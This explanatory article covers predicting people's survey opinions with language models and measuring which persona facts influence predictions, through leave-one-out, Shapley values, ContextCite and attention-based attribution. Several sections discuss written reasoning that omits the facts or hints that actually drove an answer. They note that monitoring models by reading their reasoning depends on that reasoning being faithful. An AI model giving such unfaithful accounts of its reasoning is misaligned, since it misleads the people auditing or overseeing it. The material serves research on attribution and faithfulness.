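# Which Persona Facts a Language Model Uses, and Whether Its Written Reasoning Says So

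## Predicting a person's opinion from a list of facts about them

Opinion prediction means guessing how a particular person would answer a survey question, using other facts about that person. Pollsters have long done this with statistical models fitted to earlier surveys. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tried it with large language models. The researchers give the model a person's age, party, religion and some earlier survey answers, add a new question, and treat its reply as a forecast. If the person has already answered the question, researchers can check the forecast against that answer. It is much harder to find out which facts produced the forecast, and the reasons the model writes down may not be the ones that influenced its answer.

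### From a prompt to a probability

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each word therefore depends only on the prompt and the words before it.

For a multiple-choice question a researcher does not have to let the model write at all. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, read off the log probability that the model assigned to each answer letter and rescaled the results so that they sum to one:

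p(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / [exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C) + …]

Here ℓ_A is the log probability of the letter A, and the sum runs over every answer except "Refused", which is handled separately. The result is a distribution over the answers, for example 60% on "a great deal" and 25% on "a fair amount". Developers of many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so a researcher has to submit the same prompt many times and count how often the model gives each letter.

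Changes in an answer distribution are often easier to compare in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A move from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log odds. A move from 95% to 99% is smaller in percentage points but adds about 1.7, because the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. A fact that pushes an already likely answer close to certainty can therefore have a large effect in log odds that looks negligible in percentage points.

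Much of the work on this task uses OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to privacy, and the answers and demographic details of the thousands of people who took each poll. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) used it to predict individuals' answers. They put a fifth of a respondent's answers on a topic into the prompt and tested the model on the rest.

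*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives a gun-policy example of such a prompt. The respondent is a widowed Asian man aged 65 or over, a US citizen living in the West, with a college education and an income below $30,000. He is a political moderate, an Independent, and a Roman Catholic who attends services once a week. Do and colleagues call these twelve declared attributes, which cover both demographics and ideology, the explicit persona. The implicit persona is the person's past opinions, from which a reader has to infer values and beliefs.

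The prompt that Do and colleagues print includes eight of those past answers. All eight also appear in a list of twenty elsewhere in their paper, and that list very probably describes the same man. Neither he nor anyone else in his household owns a gun, and as far as he knows, none of his friends do. He has fired one, though, and grew up with guns in the house. He never goes to a shooting range or watches programmes about guns. He thinks that illegal access to guns contributes a great deal to gun violence and family instability a fair amount. He considers it essential that gun owners with children keep their guns unloaded, and important but not essential that they take a safety course. He worries a lot about a health crisis and a little about paying his bills.

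The prompt lists the man's attributes and opinions, then asks a new question about how much gun violence in video games contributes to gun violence in the country. The four choices range from "a great deal" to "not at all". Each fact in the prompt is a persona item, and the man's full file has thirty-two of them. Several overlap. For example, a man with no gun at home and no friends who own one is unlikely to go to a shooting range often. Other items, such as his worry about bills, have no obvious bearing on video games.

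### Why past opinions joined the demographics

Early work prompted models with only group labels, such as an instruction to answer as a Democrat. Two people with the same labels get the same prompt and therefore the same distribution of answers, so the model cannot tell them apart, however good it is.

Predicting opinions from demographics alone is less accurate the more people with the same demographics disagree. Hwang and colleagues took pairs of OpinionQA respondents who shared their demographics and computed Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The scores clustered around 0.5 according to the paper's main text and around 0.4 according to its chart caption. Either value leaves a good deal of disagreement. In the paper's example, two Asian women, both Independents, were asked whether gun owners with children should keep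 all their guns unloaded. One called it essential, and the other called it important but not essential. Given only their demographics, the model chose the milder answer for both. It predicted different answers for them when the prompt also included some of their earlier answers about guns.

Their companion finding is weaker evidence than it seems that ideology hardly matters. Roughly 80% of the pairs of respondents who agreed on at least 70% of their common questions had different ideologies, but only about 16% of all pairs shared an ideology, so we would expect a large majority to differ anyway. The argument from shared demographics does not depend on this figure. Past opinions did help in their tests, where accuracy rose from 0.47 with demographics and ideology to 0.54 when the eight most relevant answers were added.

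Later work supports this. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated respondents to a European survey on health, ageing and retirement, and found that a model given only demographics drew its answers towards the population average. Researchers now commonly supply both kinds of persona, which improves the forecast but makes the prompt longer. The cause of a wrong answer is harder to find in a prompt with thirty-two items, some of which repeat each other, than in a prompt with one label.

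### Written reasoning

Many prompts also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and prompting for it spread from 2022 because it helped models solve problems with several steps. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning by default. This training usually rewards a correct final answer, whether or not the reasoning includes what influenced that answer.

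Reasoning changes what an answer probability means. The model samples one chain of thought out of very many possible ones, and the probability of each letter depends on which one it happened to write. The probability for the prompt as a whole is an average:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(reasoning | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, reasoning)

with the sum over all possible reasoning texts. A persona item can act through either factor. It can change what the model writes, and it can also act on the final letter directly, since the prompt is still part of the input when the model comes to choose. An item on the second route need leave no trace in the text.

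Step-by-step prompting improves opinion prediction unevenly. Do and colleagues found that it barely changed ChatGPT's accuracy (50.0% with it, 50.2% without) but raised that of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 44.2% to 52.3%. They also print two replies that ChatGPT gave to the same video-game prompt. The first answer was "not at all", and the stated reason was that the man's opinions give no indication either way. The second was "not too much", and the stated reasons were that he does not watch gun programmes, why there were guns in his childhood home, and that he expressed no worry about video games. Neither reply mentions his age, his religion, his politics or any other of the twelve attributes.

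The attributes may still have played a part. Both replies gave the letter before the explanation, as the template required, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the letter. Although the experiment is called "chain of thought", these explanations are strictly justifications written after the answer.

Do and colleagues described the general problem behind cases like this in a paper that first circulated in 2023 and appeared at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025. When a prompt contains many attributes and opinions, they wrote, it is "difficult to discern which were used in forming the prediction" and which ones the model ignored. To address this, they filtered the items and had the model discuss the remaining ones in turn. This makes the text more likely to cover every item, but it doesn't show which items the model used to form its prediction.

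Current templates mostly ask for the reasoning before the answer, but they keep it short or leave it out of the analysis. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) asks for one or two sentences of explanation "grounded in the profile", which can hardly account for a long profile, followed by the predicted answer. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the model may reason about the demographic profile before it predicts, but only the final answer enters the statistical analysis.

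### Four questions about a single item

The word "used" covers several things that call for different evidence. For any one persona item, say the man's religion, it helps to ask four questions:

1. Did the researcher supply the item?
2. Did the written reasoning mention it?
3. Did it change the answer?
4. Did it make the answer more accurate?

A researcher can read the prompt to check whether it included a fact, and read the output to check whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. To find out whether the fact changed the answer, the researcher has to run the model again with the fact removed or altered and compare the answer distributions. Measuring accuracy also requires the person's real answer, and usually the answers of many people, since one correct guess may be luck.

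The four can occur in almost any combination. A model can mention religion in its reasoning but give the same answer when the religion line is removed, or change its answer when that line changes without mentioning religion at all. A fact can also influence predictions without making them more accurate. When Do and colleagues added a single irrelevant attribute to the prompt, about 30% of ChatGPT's predictions changed, while accuracy fell by only about two points.

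Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, provide the clearest recent case of personal facts influencing a model's predictions without making them much more accurate. They gave eleven openly available models eight earlier answers from each of 1,000 Pew respondents, with or without a record of 15 demographic fields. Adding a respondent's own record reduced the error of individual predictions by only 3% for the median model, which might suggest that the models made little use of the record. The team then swapped the records at random, so that each respondent's answers were paired with another respondent's demographics.

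Among the real respondents, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. When the prompts used profiles swapped in from other people, the median model's predictions differed by 51 points between the higher and lower incomes shown. The same predictions differed by 2 points when grouped by the respondents' true incomes. The profiles strongly affected the predictions, but in a direction unrelated to the actual respondents. It is less certain how much of the 51-point difference came from the income line, because the swap changed all 15 fields together and income is correlated with education and age.

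### Who needs the answer

Survey researchers have the most immediate use for these predictions. Firms such as Qualtrics and Toluna already sell synthetic panels built from respondents' data. In 2026 Pew Research Center built a "digital twin" for each of several thousand of its panelists and had the twins retake three surveys from January, March and April of that year (*Methodology*, 2026). *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and did especially badly for some groups, among them Republicans and Black adults. To fix such an error, researchers would want to know whether the party or race label made a twin's answers differ from the person's, or whether something else in the profile did.

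Sending more facts about a person also reduces their privacy. In the Pew sample that Wang and colleagues used, four demographic fields single out 0.1% of respondents and eight earlier answers single out 18%, but the two together single out 90%. It is hard to justify sending a fact that doesn't improve the model's answer, even if it changes the answer.

Assistants that remember their users must also predict a person's opinions from a list of facts. Hwang and colleagues envisioned an assistant that keeps a growing memory of a user's opinions and retrieves the relevant ones. They also suggested telling the user which past opinion had influenced a reply, so that the user could reconsider that opinion. This is useful only if the assistant names the opinion that actually influenced the reply.

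Bias auditors need to distinguish predictions based on a person's demographic label from those based on other facts about the person. A common check on synthetic respondents is whether they reproduce known differences between groups, but Wang and colleagues show that a model can pass much of this check by answering from the demographic label. An auditor who reads only the model's written reasoning may miss this if the model writes about a man's past answers but bases its prediction on his ethnicity.

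Finally, some people monitor models by reading their reasoning for signs of error or misconduct. This relies on the reasoning mentioning the considerations that changed the output. Opinion prediction is a convenient task for testing whether it does, because the researcher wrote the list of facts, can delete or change any of them, and can compare the effect on the prediction with what the model wrote.

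## What it means for a model to use an item

A persona item's influence is the difference between the model's answer distribution when the prompt contains the item and its answer distribution when the item is removed or replaced. This difference depends on both prompts, so a claim such as "his party changed the prediction" is incomplete until the researcher says whether his party was removed or what replaced it.

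### Deleting, blanking and replacing

Suppose a man's profile contains the line "Party: Republican". A researcher can delete the line, change it to "Party: not recorded", or change it to "Party: Democrat".

With the line deleted, the model may still guess the party. If another line describes the man as very conservative, "Republican" is a safe guess, and the model's answer will probably change little. Writing "Not recorded" withholds the party but also implies that there was a party question and the man's answer is missing. People who skip such a question may differ from those who answer it, and the model's prediction may reflect that. Writing "Democrat" compares the model's answers for two parties. A bias auditor usually wants this comparison, but it doesn't show how the model would answer without knowing the party.

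As an invented example, suppose the model gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.82 with the Republican line, 0.80 with the line deleted, 0.76 with the party changed to "not recorded" and 0.55 with it changed to "Democrat". The influence of the party line is then 0.02, 0.06 or 0.27, depending on which change is used, and all three figures are correct.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, gave the name "context attribution" to the task of scoring each part of a prompt for its influence on an output. They removed sentences by deleting them, and noted that a placeholder would have been an equally possible design choice. Researchers who explain ordinary statistical models have argued about this choice for longer, because most such models cannot run with an input missing. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists three common ways to fill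 the gap:

- a fixed baseline value, the same for everyone;
- values drawn at random from the whole sample (the marginal distribution);
- values drawn only from cases that match on the remaining inputs (the conditional distribution).

When two items overlap, the last two methods can give very different results. If the replacement party comes from the whole sample, our very conservative man will often become a Democrat, a rare combination in life that may produce a large change. If it comes only from other very conservative people, he will nearly always stay a Republican, and the measured influence of party will be close to zero. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the scores from the three methods different names, and *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that the method of removal can significantly change both the scores and their meaning. The record swap by Wang and colleagues was close to a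 marginal replacement of 15 fields at once.

We can't learn about the man himself from these edits. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that marginal replacement changes the values that enter the computer and leaves the real-world attributes alone. Changing "Republican" to "Democrat" shows how the model responds to the word, but not how the man's opinions would change if he switched parties.

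### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which sorts a large family of explanation methods, identifies two design choices besides what to put in the item's place: which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the effects of many removals in one score per item. Two ways of summarising matter most for persona prompts.

Let N be the set of all n items and S any subset of it. Write v(S) for the probability the model assigns to one chosen answer when the prompt contains only the items in S. Survey researchers already run a few of these prompts for other reasons. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) includes baselines in which the model sees only the question, or the question and a single attribute such as "You are Male". *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares a prompt containing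 a persona of eight attributes with the same prompt without them. The second comparison gives the influence of the whole persona, v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, but not how much each attribute contributes.

The leave-one-out score is the change when one item goes and all the others stay:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, apply it to sentences in a prompt. For a persona item i it is

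φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

with the sum over every subset S that does not contain i. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Start with an empty profile, add the items one at a time in some order, and note how much the probability changes when item i goes in. Then average that change over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the items in S come before i.

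Suppose a profile has three items: party P, ideology I and citizenship C. P and I carry nearly the same information, and C never changes the answer. The probability of the predicted answer is 0.50 with no items, 0.80 with P alone, 0.80 with I alone and 0.82 with both P and I.

Leave-one-out gives P and I each a score of 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02. For the Shapley value, P adds 0.30 in the half of the orders where it goes in before I, and 0.02 in the half where it goes in after I. The average is 0.16, and I gets the same score. C adds nothing in any order, so both of its scores are 0.

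The 0.02 measures the effect of deleting only the party line from this prompt, which lowers the probability by two points. It doesn't show that the model ignored party, or that both lines can be deleted together because either can be deleted alone. Deleting P and I together lowers the probability by 32 points, although their leave-one-out scores add up to only 4 points.

The Shapley values add up to 0.32. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) lists summing to the total effect as one of the four axioms that together single out the Shapley value. The others are that interchangeable items get equal scores, that an item that never changes the result gets 0, and that scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. But in this example, deleting or adding the party line always changes the probability by 0.30 or 0.02, never by 0.16. The equal split follows from the axioms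 and doesn't show how the model works internally. A network that relied on party whenever it was present, and on ideology only when party was missing, could produce the same four probabilities.

C's value of zero also holds only for this person, this question and this way of removing the line. The probability could still change if the line said that the man was not a citizen. A Shapley value of 0 does not by itself prove that an item is inert, because an item that raises the probability in some orders and lowers it in others can average to zero. We know that C is inert in this example only because we stipulated it.

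Chen and colleagues built a test case that shows the same split between the scores. Six of its ten sentences concern a painkiller dose, and the other four are irrelevant notices. Two of the six state the new dose, and another two name the official who issued it. Leave-one-out gave these four sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as a sentence on hallway lights, while their Shapley scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.8. The scores came from a small network trained to rank sentences, so the case illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence of how a large language model uses sentences. The choice of method hardly mattered on ordinary benchmark questions, where the two ranked supporting sentences above distractors with accuracies of 0.784 and 0.779 on one dataset and were almost identical on another. Persona lists are probably closer to the test case, because their items often overlap,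 as in the gun-policy example.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose scoring an item by how much it tells us about the output once we know everything else in the prompt. They want to keep a repeated instruction from looking like agreement among several independent sources. In their example, a person asks the way to a café, two passers-by say to turn left, a third gives different directions, and the person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues say that the first speaker should get the credit and the second almost none. But they prove that their formula gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each, which would leave the left turn unexplained. This type of score is good for finding what is unique in a prompt but poor for finding what the answer depended on.

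### Items that matter only together

Redundancy makes leave-one-out scores too small to account for the total, but other combinations of items make them too large. Suppose one item reads "He and his neighbour always agree about gun permits" and another reads "His neighbour opposes gun permits". The model gives "opposes" a probability of 0.90 with both items, but 0.50 with only one or neither.

Each item on its own adds nothing. Deleting either one from the full prompt removes the whole effect, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0.40, and the two scores add up to twice the actual effect. Each item's Shapley value is 0.20, because it adds nothing in the half of the orders where it goes in first and 0.40 in the half where it goes in second.

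| Item | Added alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ideology | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Citizenship | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with neighbour | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour's view | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Party and the neighbour's view have similar Shapley values, yet they work in opposite ways. One extra number separates them, the interaction:

v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither)

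It is −0.28 for party and ideology, which means they overlap, and +0.40 for the two items about the neighbour, which means they depend on each other for their effect. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) draws the same distinction for search tools, using an information-theoretic measure with the opposite sign convention, and describes synergy as information that emerges only from the tools in combination. No list of single-item scores can show whether items overlap or depend on each other.

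### Effects that pass through the written reasoning

When the model reasons before it answers, the researcher must also decide whether to let it write new reasoning after an item is deleted or to keep the old reasoning in place. With new reasoning, the change in the answer is the item's total effect. With the old reasoning, the change is only the direct effect, the part that reaches the answer without passing through the text.

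In the earlier example, the model predicts how a Roman Catholic who attends services every week would answer a question about video games and gun violence. With the church line in the prompt, the model might write, "He probably thinks violent entertainment is bad for children", and then give "a fair amount" a probability of 0.70. Without the line, it might write something else and give 0.45, so the line's total effect would be 0.25. If the researcher then deleted the church line but kept the sentence about entertainment, and the probability stayed at 0.70, the direct effect would be zero. The church line would have changed the answer only through the reasoning text, even though that text never mentions religion.

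Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes for hints, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Write p(prompt, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer, x and r for the prompt with the hint and the reasoning it produces, and x₀ and r₀ for the same things without the hint. Their two quantities are

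natural direct effect = p(x, r₀) − p(x₀, r₀)

natural indirect effect = p(x₀, r) − p(x₀, r₀)

They applied these to reasoning texts that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. Most of the effect was direct when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, but most of it went through the reasoning when black squares marked the answer. The split between texts that did and did not mention the hint is rough, because the automatic judge that sorted them had a precision of only 36%.

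Two effects defined like this need not add up to the total, because the reasoning may affect the answer more when the hint is also there to support it. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), which studies reasoning in mixed languages, defines the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect, so the two always add up. The percentage of an effect that "went through the reasoning" therefore depends partly on the formula used.

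In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) moved reasoning written in response to a hint into prompts without the hint. They took 40 exam questions on which a hint raised a model's rate of choosing a wrong answer by at least ten points, and for each question one reasoning text that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each text off after each sentence in turn and had the model finish each opening part 100 times. The more of the text they carried over, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual rather than due to any single sentence.

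Macar and colleagues' résumé test is closer to a persona prompt. A model decided whether to interview applicants whose résumés were identical except for a name that suggested ethnicity and gender. They estimated that the kinds of sentences the model wrote, such as ones about whether the applicant was overqualified, mediated on average 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and white men. The exact percentage is not very reliable, because it comes from a regression on eight résumés and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of them.

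Holding the reasoning fixed can make a persona item's direct effect look small when the reasoning repeats that item. If the old text contains the words "as a Republican, he", deleting the party line still leaves the party in the prompt. This is redundancy again, between a persona item and a sentence that the model wrote.

When the model reasons afresh, two runs of the same prompt can produce different reasoning and different answers. Macar and colleagues argue that a single reasoning text is never enough for a causal claim. To tell 0.82 from 0.80 by counting answers, with a standard error of one percentage point on the difference, a researcher would need about 3,000 runs of each prompt. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is nearly six percentage points, too large to distinguish the leave-one-out score for party from chance variation.

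### Items that are there and change nothing

An item can have no effect even when the model does not ignore it. It may be redundant, as party nearly was. It may affect the answer only in combination with another item that is missing from the profile. Or it may support the answer the model would have given anyway.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) gives an idea of how common the last case is in question answering by comparing a model's answers with and without the accompanying text for 400 contexts. In 54 of them (13.5%), the model gave the same correct answer either way, with almost no variation between runs. In another 41, it was just as consistent without the text but wrong. For the 54, removing the text cannot show whether the model processed the text and confirmed that it agreed with what it had learned in training, or answered from training alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this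 consequence in their method, since they hold that an answer that comes from training should not be attributed to any part of the prompt.

They also distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. A passage that a model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it. A line in a persona prompt will often do the opposite, supporting an answer without causing it. The line "US citizen" is an example if the model already assumes that respondents in an American poll are citizens. Deleting that line wouldn't show whether the model takes it into account, because the model would fill in the same value. Changing it to "not a US citizen" would be a better test.

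Measuring in percentage points can also hide an effect, because changes near certainty look small on that scale. If the researcher records only the most probable answer letter, a change in probability will not show unless it changes which letter is most probable.

### One person or many

Each score so far is for one prompt about one person. An average over many people can hide the effects on individuals. Suppose the line "Independent" lowers the predicted support for stricter gun laws by ten points for each of 500 liberals and raises it by ten points for each of 500 conservatives. The average effect is zero, although the line changed every prediction. An average effect of five points could mean five points for everybody, or 25 points for a fifth of the people and nothing for the rest.

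This matters for simulations that report only group results. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* averages the answer distributions of 30 simulated people for each group, so opposite shifts cancel out. Something similar happened in the experiment by Do and colleagues, where an irrelevant attribute changed many individual predictions but barely changed overall accuracy. Conversely, the 51-point income gap that Wang and colleagues found across swapped profiles doesn't measure how far the income line moved the prediction for any particular respondent.

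*Explaining by Removing* distinguishes methods that track the model's prediction from methods that track its error against the true answers, often over a whole dataset. Survey firms mostly need to know about the error. Explaining why the model gave a certain answer about a certain man requires tracking the prediction, and his real opinion is irrelevant.

### Which score for which question

In the worked example the influence of party is 0.30, 0.02 or 0.16, and replacing the party instead of deleting it would give another figure again. More data would not settle which one is right. "Which items were used?" leaves open what else is in the prompt, what replaces the item, whether the model may reason again, and whether the question is about one person or a thousand. More specific questions do have suitable scores:

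| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Can this one line go, for privacy or brevity? | Leave-one-out on the full prompt |
| Can these five lines go? | Delete all five together |
| How should the persona's total effect be divided among its items? | Shapley value |
| Would the prediction differ if the label said another ethnicity? | Replace the value and let the model reason afresh |
| Did an item influence the answer by a route outside the written reasoning? | Direct effect, with the reasoning held fixed |
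| Does the item improve forecasts? | Change in error over many people with known answers |

Most of these comparisons need only a handful of different prompts, even if each has to run many times. The Shapley value needs far more, and *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* puts the practical limit for calculating it exactly at about 15 or 20 inputs. The man in the gun-policy example has 32 persona items, which form more than four billion subsets, so researchers have to estimate the scores for a profile like his from a small sample of prompts.

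## Methods for dividing influence among many items in a prompt

For the 32 persona items in the gun-policy example, leave-one-out scores take only 33 runs of the model, one with the full profile and one for each item removed. Shapley values handle overlapping items better but take far more runs, even to estimate.

Chen and colleagues estimate Shapley values by randomly sampling orders in which to add the items to the prompt. They used 50 orders for contexts of about ten sentences. With the same number of orders, a profile of 32 items would take about 1,600 model runs.

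They also prove a limit on the error. For 50 orders of 32 items, with the language model's own probability as the score, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that every estimate is within 0.53 of the true value. Reducing that to 0.05 would take more than 180,000 runs. The limit is loose because it allows for items whose effect varies between −1 and +1. Real errors are usually much smaller. In the earlier example, the party line added either 0.30 or 0.02, and 50 random orders would estimate its average effect with a standard error of about 0.02.

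### Random deletions and a linear fit

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published along with the term "context attribution", scores every item from a few dozen runs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Have the model respond to the full context, and keep that response.
3. Toss a fair coin for each source to decide whether to keep it, and delete the rest. Repeat this to get many shortened contexts.
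4. For each shortened context, compute the probability that the model would write the original response. The model doesn't have to write anything new, because a single pass over the old response gives the probability of each of its tokens, and the product is the probability of the whole.
5. Convert each probability to log odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear equation better.
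6. Fit the equation below, where v_i is 1 if source i was kept and 0 if it was deleted.

log odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight w_i is the score of source i. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences from only 32 runs. Ordinary regression can't do this, since countless sets of 98 weights would fit 32 results perfectly. They used a method called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

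Σ (observed log odds − fitted log odds)² + λ Σ |w_i|

The second term is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. This makes sense if only a few sources matter, which was usually true for news summaries and question answering. Even in long contexts, few sources changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when deleted. In the 98-sentence example, two sentences had most of the influence, and deleting both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

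To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sources and measured how far the log probability of the response fell. They also deleted new random sets of sources, summed the scores of the remaining sources, and compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities. On three datasets and two small open models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. When they planted a malicious instruction in the context, the instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time. A persona is a harder case because many weak items may contribute to the prediction.

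With unlimited runs and no penalty, each weight would equal the item's average effect on the log odds over all subsets of the other items, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. Unlike the Shapley value, it counts every subset equally, so subsets of about half the items dominate the average. The party line in the earlier example has a Banzhaf value of 0.76 but a leave-one-out score of only 0.13, both in log odds. Random deletion therefore detects the influence of overlapping items, which leave-one-out mostly misses. But a typical shortened profile has only 16 of the man's 32 items, so the weights mostly describe how the model responds when about half the profile is missing.

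### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Thirty-three runs are manageable for one respondent and one question, but 1,000 respondents and 100 questions would require 3.3 million. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to reduce the computation.

One shortcut is to reuse calculations. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting an item doesn't affect the calculations for anything before it. Storing those earlier calculations halves the work in theory, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster, with no change in the scores apart from rounding.

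Another method is to delete whole paragraphs first, then score single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. We shouldn't expect such close agreement for a persona with overlapping items such as party and ideology. Deleting both lines together would correctly show that the pair is important, but deleting each line separately would then give scores near zero. Comparing the pair's score with the sum of the two separate scores would at least show that the items overlap.

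The largest speedup comes from having a small model score the large model's response. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the target, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with the target's own scores, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.88. All the shortcuts together made scoring more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. These tests used questions whose answers were in the text, where a large and a small model are likely to rely on the same sentence. A small model may be a worse substitute in opinion prediction, because the two models may have learned quite different associations between, say, Catholicism and video games.

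### Attention weights and derivatives

Another method estimates each item's influence from the model's attention weights, without deleting anything from the prompt. When a model computes the next token, components called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier token, which controls how much information the head takes from that token. An 8-billion-parameter model has about a thousand heads. Averaging their weights gives fairly accurate attributions for some models and poor ones for others.

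Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that some heads are much more informative than others. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ_h for each head h:

score of item i = Σ θ_h × (attention from head h to item i)

AT2 uses the attention-head coefficients that best predicted the effects of random deletions in 2,000 training examples, with 32 deletions each. Finding them takes about 64,000 runs for each language model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run, and the scores were about as accurate as those from a separate linear fit with many deletions. Compared with making 32 runs per profile, AT2 saves computation only after about 2,000 profiles. AT2 doesn't delete anything from the profile it scores, so if the heads behave differently on lists of personal facts than on the training examples, the scores will be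 wrong without any visible sign. A researcher should therefore check some of them with real deletions.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate leave-one-out scores with a mathematical guarantee. They replace deletion with a dial for each item. Turning the dial from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted) gradually removes the item from the attention calculation. The output is then a smooth function of the dials, so they can expand it as a Taylor series around the full prompt. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's derivatives, gives the first-order terms for all items at once. They estimate the higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions, a technique known as sketching.

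The guarantee holds only if the model's output is "stable", which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Let T_r stand for all the coefficients of order r, and ‖T_r‖ for the square root of the sum of their squares. The condition is

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

where α(B) must not grow with the number of items. The number of model evaluations needed for an error of ε is then proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

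Their experiment used only one prompt with 12 passages and a 1-billion-parameter model. They computed the exact effect of the passage containing the answer instead of estimating it. Among the other passages, the coefficients shrank over the four orders they examined, as stability requires. They note that computing all 12 scores directly may be faster, and the same is probably true of 32 persona items. The method would be more useful for scoring thousands of separate words.

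| Method | Runs for a 32-item profile | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 33 | Exact, but near zero for overlapping items |
| Sampled Shapley values | About 1,600 for 50 orders | Error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in published tests | Matched or beat four simpler methods with 32 runs |
| AttriBoT | Up to 33, most of them cheaper | Correlation of 0.94 between an 8B and a 70B model's scores |
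| AT2 | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training | Similar to a linear fit with many deletions |
| Sketching | Doesn't grow with the number of items | Proof under the stability condition, and one 12-passage test |

### Items that work in combination

The linear equation in ContextCite has no term for two items that matter only together. In the earlier example about a neighbour, the probability was 0.90 with both items and 0.50 with one or neither. The best linear fit gives each item a weight of 1.10 and predicts a probability of 0.63 with one item and 0.37 with neither. Large prediction errors on deletions left out of the fit suggest that items interact.

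A researcher can add an interaction term for each pair of items, but 32 items form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Liaw and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kang, Erginbas and others (2024) that provably recovers such interactions if they are few and randomly located. The interactions in a persona may well be few, but they are unlikely to be randomly located, since a man's opinions about guns probably interact more with each other than with his worry about bills.

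With 32 items, one can also test every pair directly in the full profile. This takes 529 runs: one with everything present, 32 with one item missing and 496 with two missing. The interaction formula is the same as for party and ideology, with the other 30 items present in all four runs.

This test misses some larger groups. If any one of three items is enough to produce the answer, deleting any two of them changes nothing, so no pair appears to interact.

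### Scoring the gun-policy profile

Suppose an open model predicts "not too much" for the man in the gun-policy example, and a researcher uses ContextCite to find out why.

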